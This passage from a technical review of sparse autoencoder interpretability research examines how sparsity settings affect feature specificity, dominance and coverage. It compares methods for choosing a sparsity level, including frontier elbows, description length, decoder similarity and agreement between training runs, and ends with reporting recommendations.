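| RAVEL | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

SAEs with better reconstruction had less explainable features but did better when researchers used those features to make targeted changes. Zhang and Wang's explanation is that an SAE must capture a concept before anyone can use its features to change it. If the SAE has lost the information about which country a city is in, removing or swapping features can't change the country, however precise they are. This explanation is simpler than the face-value reading, that sparsity makes activation more specific and effects less specific. The near-perfect correlation for RAVEL also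 supports it, since a test that depended strongly on how cleanly features separate attributes should not follow reconstruction so closely.

### The features that do most of the work

An average over features gives the same weight to one that fires on every token and one that fires once in a million. Zhang and Wang therefore also examined each feature's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input:

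$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x})=\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_j f_j(\mathbf{x})}.$$

In the median SAE, the 10 most frequently active features together supplied an average of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

Sparser SAEs tended to concentrate activation in a few features, a trend that held in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design on GPT-2 small. Lower L0 doesn't automatically produce this concentration. If every feature fired half as often, each would have about twice the share of activation when it fired, and its average share would stay the same. The trend therefore means that sparsity reduces activation mainly in the less dominant features.

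The dominant features were also somewhat harder to explain. Across all the SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features had an average DAME score of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing rates or allowed longer explanations. But in the SAEs they trained on GPT-2 small, the dominant features scored 2.7 points higher than the others.

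A test on synthetic data does not rely on the language model's judgement. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on data with 128 planted concepts and compared how strongly each feature's activation correlated with the two concepts it matched best. A small difference means the feature responds to both. In 71 of the 105 SAEs, this difference was significantly smaller for the most dominant features. In a related test on 210 synthetic SAEs, the dominant features were more likely to fire outside a single concept.

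So a rise in average specificity may not help much with the features that supply most of the reconstruction. If a stronger penalty made thousands of rare features more specific but shifted activation towards a few vague ones, the average feature would become more specific while the typical unit of activation became less so. Zhang and Wang report the gap in explanation scores at every sparsity level and find no clear trend, so their results allow for this possibility but don't show that it happens.

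### Whether more concepts gain a feature

Schuster's simulation directly tests whether sparsity helps an SAE cover more concepts, because the hidden variables that generate the data are known. In the smaller version, three hidden variables generate the activity of five artificial genes, and an ordinary autoencoder compresses this activity to four numbers. Schuster trained SAEs on these numbers with λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 and with 2 to 1,000 times as many features as inputs. A feature counted as matching a variable if their correlation was at least 0.95.

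Plain ReLU SAEs gave the best balance at λ = 0.001 with 5 to 50 times as many features as inputs. Recovery was good at these settings, with about one to five features per variable. Larger values of λ sharply increased the number of dead features, while at smaller values, widening the SAE produced more duplicates. With the extra input offset that Bricken and colleagues use, the best λ was 0.0001.

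This simulation is weak evidence about larger models. The model can easily represent three variables in four numbers without superposition. The variables are also not sparse, since one of them is present in most samples, but the argument that sparsity separates causes assumes that only a few are present at a time. Correlation is also higher when a feature follows the amount of a variable, so it doesn't distinguish specificity from sensitivity.

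Schuster varied λ from 0.0001 to 1 on real bone marrow cells and measured live features and reconstruction, but reported annotations only for λ = 0.001. At that setting, 4,374 of the 5,318 live features (82%) matched at least one Gene Ontology term. This is one of the highest annotation rates in the literature on single-cell models, but the matches were often vague. The average live feature matched 95.5 terms, and some terms applied to more than 2,500 features. Only 908 live features were significantly more active in one cell type than in all the others. The rest can still be specific to a process that several cell types share, as Schuster found for a feature linked to gas transport and ion balance.

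The same cells, width and λ gave a different picture when Schuster used activations from Geneformer.

| | multiDGD | Geneformer |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | 5,318 | 7,073 |
| Annotation rate | 82% | 75% |
| Average terms per live feature | 95.5 | 48.7 |
| Different terms matched | 2,499 | 2,596 |
| Features specific to one cell type | 908 | 409 |

The multiDGD SAE has a higher annotation rate than the Geneformer SAE and more features specific to one cell type. The Geneformer SAE covers slightly more terms and has about half as many terms per feature. If these were two points in a sweep of λ, which SAE looked more specific would depend on the measure.

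Results from protein models are no clearer. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer of ESM-2-8M, with λ between 0.07 and 0.2, and kept the one whose best features matched known protein concepts most closely. The thousands of matched features they report come from these selected SAEs, one per layer. The full set of runs would also be hard to use as a test of sparsity, because the learning rate varied by a factor of 10,000 while λ varied by less than a factor of three. Their selection criterion favours coverage of concepts, since it averages the best score for each concept and gives no credit for additional features that match the same concept.

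An SAE's features can become more specific without representing more concepts. Zhang and Wang describe a pattern they call feature sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. A general feature for colour might become one feature for colour in descriptions of clothes and another for colour in descriptions of landscapes. Only one fires at a time, so L0 stays low, and both are live and specific even though they represent the same concept.

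Zhang and Wang found a real case of sharding in a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and the other on possessive words such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times, the second fired 57 times, and they fired together 7 times. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations in a set of test prompts made the same word more likely. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other also fired, which is compatible with absorption. Zhang and Wang don't report whether sharding becomes more common as L0 falls, so sparsity could raise specificity in this way without raising coverage, but this hasn't been established.

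### Whether the same feature becomes more specific

Few experiments compare features for the same concept across sparsity levels. The clearest evidence comes from Chanin and colleagues' study of first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B, which found that these features had higher specificity and lower sensitivity in sparser SAEs. Letters allow this comparison because researchers can search each SAE for the feature that best matches a given letter.

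A larger λ can produce this change without improving the feature's direction. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, for example, is more specific when it fires strongly. If a larger λ only removed its weak activations, its specificity would rise from 81% towards 98%, but it would miss more Arabic text. Applying a threshold to the original SAE would have the same effect without retraining. Comparing the two would show whether training with a stronger penalty does anything more, but none of the sweeps described above includes this comparison.

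Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the test. Suppose a concept appears on 1,000 tokens and a feature for it changes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Smaller λ | Larger λ |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the concept | 900 | 500 |
| Fires on something else | 300 | 25 |
| Specificity | 75% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

A relevance rubric would show an improvement, an F1 score would show a decline, and a test that uses only the strongest activations would probably show no change. If a dictionary had many such features, three reasonable studies could reach different conclusions about the same SAEs.

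### Sparsity range and width

Tests at different values of L0 can also disagree because lowering L0 need not always help. In the synthetic experiments, mixed features appeared when L0 was far above or far below the true number of causes. Specificity might therefore rise as L0 falls from 1,000 to 100, then drop by the time L0 reaches 5. The lowest L0 that Jacquier and colleagues tested was 32, and every SAE in their study may have been in the range where lowering L0 helps. Their trend doesn't show what would happen at an L0 of 8.

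Width matters because it changes how often each feature fires. At k = 32 and 8,192 live features, the average feature fires on 0.39% of inputs. An SAE with k = 128 and 32,768 live features has the same average. If features are narrow mainly because they fire less often, making the dictionary four times as wide could narrow them as much as dividing k by four, and with better reconstruction. Jacquier and colleagues varied k at a single width, so their results can't separate the effect of k itself from the effect of firing less often. Zhang and Wang found that the negative relation between explanation scores and loss recovered was weaker in wider SAEs. This is consistent with extra width avoiding some of the trade-off, although wider SAEs are also more prone to absorption.

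## How to choose a sparsity level

Lowering L0 can make features more specific in one range and mix them in another. Most researchers train SAEs at several values of λ or k and pick the point where reconstruction stops improving quickly as L0 rises. Others count the bits needed to describe the activations, measure how similar the feature directions are, or compare several training runs. None of these methods measures specificity directly, and they are generally better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

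### The elbow of the frontier

The elbow is the bend in the sparsity-reconstruction frontier where reconstruction stops improving quickly as more features become active. Choosing this sparsity level avoids many extra active features that barely improve reconstruction.

In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) used this method for two SAEs on the image model CLIP. The local SAE has 8,192 features and works on small image patches, and the global SAE has 2,048 features and works on the whole image. Plots of explained variance against L0 bent at 12–16 for the local SAE and 32–64 for the global one, and they chose k = 12 and k = 64. The TopK versions explained 91.1% and 94.7% of the variance, with at most 0.14% of features dead. For a second model, DINOv2, they kept the same share of features active, which gave k = 12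 and k = 96.

The global elbow spans a factor of two, so it only partly determines the choice of sparsity level. The elbow can also depend on the range of the sweep. Suppose the unexplained variance is proportional to 1/L0, and define the elbow as the point on the curve furthest from a straight line between its two ends. The elbow is then at the geometric mean of the smallest and largest L0 tested. For the same curve, a sweep from 4 to 256 puts the elbow at 32, and a sweep from 4 to 1,024 puts it at 64.

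The elbow also takes only reconstruction into account, which can favour mixed features over correct ones when L0 is too low.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed reconstruction error. This is an application of the minimum description length principle. They imagine sending the feature activations to someone who has the decoder and can rebuild the original vector. For each active feature, the message has to state which feature it is and how strongly it fires. With $D$ features in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the length is at most about

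$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A wider dictionary can reach the same error with fewer active features, but identifying each one takes more bits. The table shows four SAEs with equal error and $B$ = 7 (the widths and L0 values are invented).

| Width | L0 | Bits per active feature | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 16,384 | 60 | 21 | 1,260 |
| 1,048,576 | 50 | 27 | 1,350 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 45 | 37 | 1,665 |

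The second SAE has the shortest description, although the last is both the widest and the sparsest. Doubling the width adds one bit per active feature, so starting from 16,384 features, it shortens the description only if L0 falls by more than 4.5%.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to published SAEs for GPT-2, which have 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. The description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 original entries at the same precision. A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens is the other extreme. Only one feature would be active, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits and giving its strength another 7, for a total of 2,006. The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies by the 7 bits instead of adding them, but the SAE has the shortest description either way. The comparison is rough, because the SAE loses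 7% of the variance while the other two codes lose none. It also leaves out the size of the dictionary, which would be impossibly large in the last case.

They also trained SAEs of different widths on handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same error. The shortest description came from an SAE whose features resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Denser SAEs had features for small fragments, and sparser ones had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset.

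Description length can also determine whether a joint feature for two concepts is worth adding. Suppose A and B each appear on 10% of inputs, and the message only has to state which features fire. Separate features for A and B take 0.94 bits per input. Replacing them with three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, always lowers L0. But if A and B are independent, the description grows to 0.95 bits. If they appear together on 8% of inputs, the description shrinks to 0.69 bits, so the joint feature is worth adding.

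This does not prevent absorption. In the earlier example, A appeared on 25% of inputs and B on 5%, always together with A. Separate features take 1.10 bits per input and the absorbed code takes 1.01, so the shorter description has a gap in the A feature. If the message encodes B only when A is present, separate features take 0.99 bits, which makes them the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest SAEs with tree-shaped dictionaries that could use this saving.

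The method is hard to use in practice mainly because it requires the autoencoders being compared to have equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method can't be used to choose an L0 for a fixed width, because changing L0 also changes the error. Researchers have to vary both width and L0 to find combinations that reconstruct equally well. The result can also depend on the error they allow and the precision they assume for each strength.

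### Similarity between feature directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own method uses only the decoder. It takes the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ feature directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j|.$$

When L0 is too low or too high, many features mix in the same concepts, which makes their directions more similar. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular features each have a component of 0.3 along a third direction, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. On synthetic data, the average similarity between features was lowest at the true L0. The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. An SAE with room for only the 25 most common of 50 ground-truth features did best at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11.

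The language-model experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values. A separate check used more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier has to recognise a property of a text from a few SAE features. On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values but rose sharply when L0 was low. In both models, the elbow where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise sharply as L0 decreases was at an L0 of about 200, where probing also worked best.

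This is the strongest evidence that any of these methods works on real language models. On Gemma, however, the researchers had to use the elbow instead of the minimum, which requires some of the same judgement as reading a frontier. They recommend the statistic mainly for detecting an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, and advise combining it with other tests. They consider it most useful for models in fields such as biology and chemistry, which may lack labelled probing tasks.

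If their estimate is right, many published SAEs are too sparse. They put the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at around 200 to 250, but most of the open SAEs they surveyed, across several models, had an L0 below 100.

A single L0 may also not suit every feature. On layer 12, most features' directions overlapped less with typical activations at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group overlapped far more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing at high L0. In synthetic tests, their L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties, so a plateau in a plot of L0 against the penalty may also help identify a good L0.

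The average similarity over all pairs of features can miss problems that affect only a few features at a time. With 32,768 features, there are 537 million pairs. If each feature had a similarity of 0.7 with one other feature, as absorption can produce, those pairs would raise the average by at most 0.00004. For comparison, random directions in Gemma-2-2B average about 0.017. The average can therefore detect mixing throughout the dictionary, but absorption would barely change it.

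Using it also requires a full sweep of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to adjust L0 automatically during training. They started with a high L0 because too low a value can do lasting damage. This worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

### Comparing several copies

If an SAE finds real structure, another SAE trained from a different random start should find the same structure. This suggests choosing the sparsity level at which independent runs agree most.

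An early method with several copies works differently. Negri, Bergamini and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Representation of Composite Data with Replicated Autoencoders*, trained copies together and pulled their weights towards a shared centre:

$$\sum_{r}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_r) + \kappa\sum_{r}\|\mathbf{w}_r-\mathbf{w}^*\|^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_r$ holds the weights of copy $r$, $\mathbf{w}^*$ is the centre, and the coupling κ grows during training. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ includes an L1 penalty on a narrow middle layer. If one copy settles on a solution that works only for very precise weights, which is often a sign of overfitting, the others pull it away from that solution. The researchers usually keep only the central network.

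One way to choose the penalty is to measure the reconstruction error on test data at different penalties. The error rises slowly as the penalty increases, then quickly after a bend. Two connected straight lines are fitted to this curve, and the chosen penalty is the one where the lines meet. The number of units still active at that penalty is an estimate of how many features the data contains.

On synthetic data, the bend coincided with the best recovery of the planted features. A single autoencoder recovered all the features when there were 80 but not when there were 160. The replicated one recovered them all in both cases and worked over a wider range of penalties. Replication therefore makes the result less sensitive to the penalty, but it doesn't select the penalty. At strong penalties, the replicated autoencoder kept more units live than the single one and used a smaller share of them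 on each input, with a similar L1 norm.

Independently trained SAEs often share few features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between training runs of an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The overlap was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

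Features that don't recur across runs may still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features can span the same low-dimensional space in every run. For example, two runs might span the same plane with perpendicular pairs of features, one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other. Each feature would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its closest counterpart in the other run.

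High agreement between runs doesn't prove that features are correct, because at too low an L0 different runs may well learn the same mixtures. Choosing L0 by agreement alone could therefore favour a reproducible error, or a dictionary that leaves out rare concepts.

### How practitioners decide

In practice, researchers often combine several measurements with their own judgement. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, used SAEs to build image classifiers that predict named concepts, then use those concepts to predict the class. They found no single configuration that worked for all their datasets and models. The table shows the configurations they chose.

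| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| λ | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| L0 | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Loss recovered | 89.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Concepts in the final classifier | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

The ImageNet SAE has twice the λ of the skin-lesion SAE but also more than twice the L0, so λ is a poor indicator of sparsity when the model and data change.

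De Santis and colleagues checked reconstruction error, L0, recovered loss and recovered accuracy. They also plotted how often each feature fired, looking for a clear gap between useful features and those that were dead or nearly dead, and inspected the images that most strongly activated randomly selected features. When the other measures looked good, most features seemed interpretable, although they note that this isn't guaranteed. They then removed rarely active features as long as the recovered loss fell by no more than about 1 percentage point.

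Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) used a simpler procedure in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark on removing concepts from image models. They tested k = 32, 64 and 128 with several learning rates and a single random seed, and chose k = 64 for its balance of reconstruction and sparsity. On ImageNet, this setting explained 91% of the variance for CLIP and 92% for SigLIP, but only 80% for DINOv2. The amount of information lost therefore differs between models at the same L0, which could affect comparisons between them.

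### Tuning on the annotation rate

When the goal is to find features that match known concepts, λ can be chosen by annotation rate, but the highest rate observed will tend to overestimate that setting's true average. Suppose 20 settings all have a true average rate of 30%, and the random seed typically shifts the result by 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will have a rate of about 33.7% on average. Retraining at the chosen setting with new seeds would remove this bias, but testing the same SAE on new data wouldn't if its seed happened to produce more matching features.

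The problem is worse if researchers then use the rate as evidence that sparsity makes features specific. They chose that λ because its rate was high, so the high rate isn't independent evidence that the choice improved the features. They may even have chosen a λ whose rate is high just because it kills many unannotated features.

Choosing a model this way is common and can be reasonable when the aim is a useful dictionary. Simon and Zou selected their protein SAEs by how well they matched known concepts. Negri and colleagues used the sparsity level at the single autoencoder's bend for the replicated autoencoder too, because this gave the best results across their protein families. Both sets of results show what a well-chosen model can do, but they don't isolate the effect of sparsity.

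One solution is to choose λ without annotations, for example from the elbow or $c_{\text{dec}}$, and measure the annotation rate afterwards. Another is to tune on some concepts and report results on others. The two sets of concepts should have little overlap, since two gene pathways that share most of their genes would give nearly the same result. Researchers who want to test the effect of sparsity should also publish the whole sweep, including the settings they rejected.

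### What to report

To show how sparsity affects specificity, a study should give the following numbers for every SAE in its sweep.

| Measure | Details needed to interpret it |
|---|---|
| λ (or k) | Whether the loss sums or averages the squared error, and any warm-up |
| L0 | The value measured on held-out data |
| Width | Whether it was the same throughout the sweep |
| Live features | The number of inputs checked and any minimum activation |
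| FVU | Any normalisation, and whether one direction dominates the variance |
| Annotation rate | The test, its cut-off and the concept databases |
| Annotated features | The number, before merging features that match the same concept |
| Concept coverage | The number of concepts tested as well as the number matched |

These numbers let readers check whether an apparent gain comes from dead features, duplicate features or a wider dictionary. The precision and recall of the matched features would also show whether they had become more specific or only less sensitive.

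Each setting needs several seeds, and the study should report the spread between them. If the annotation rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds, three seeds per setting give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between two settings. A difference of 3 points would then be weak evidence that λ had any effect.
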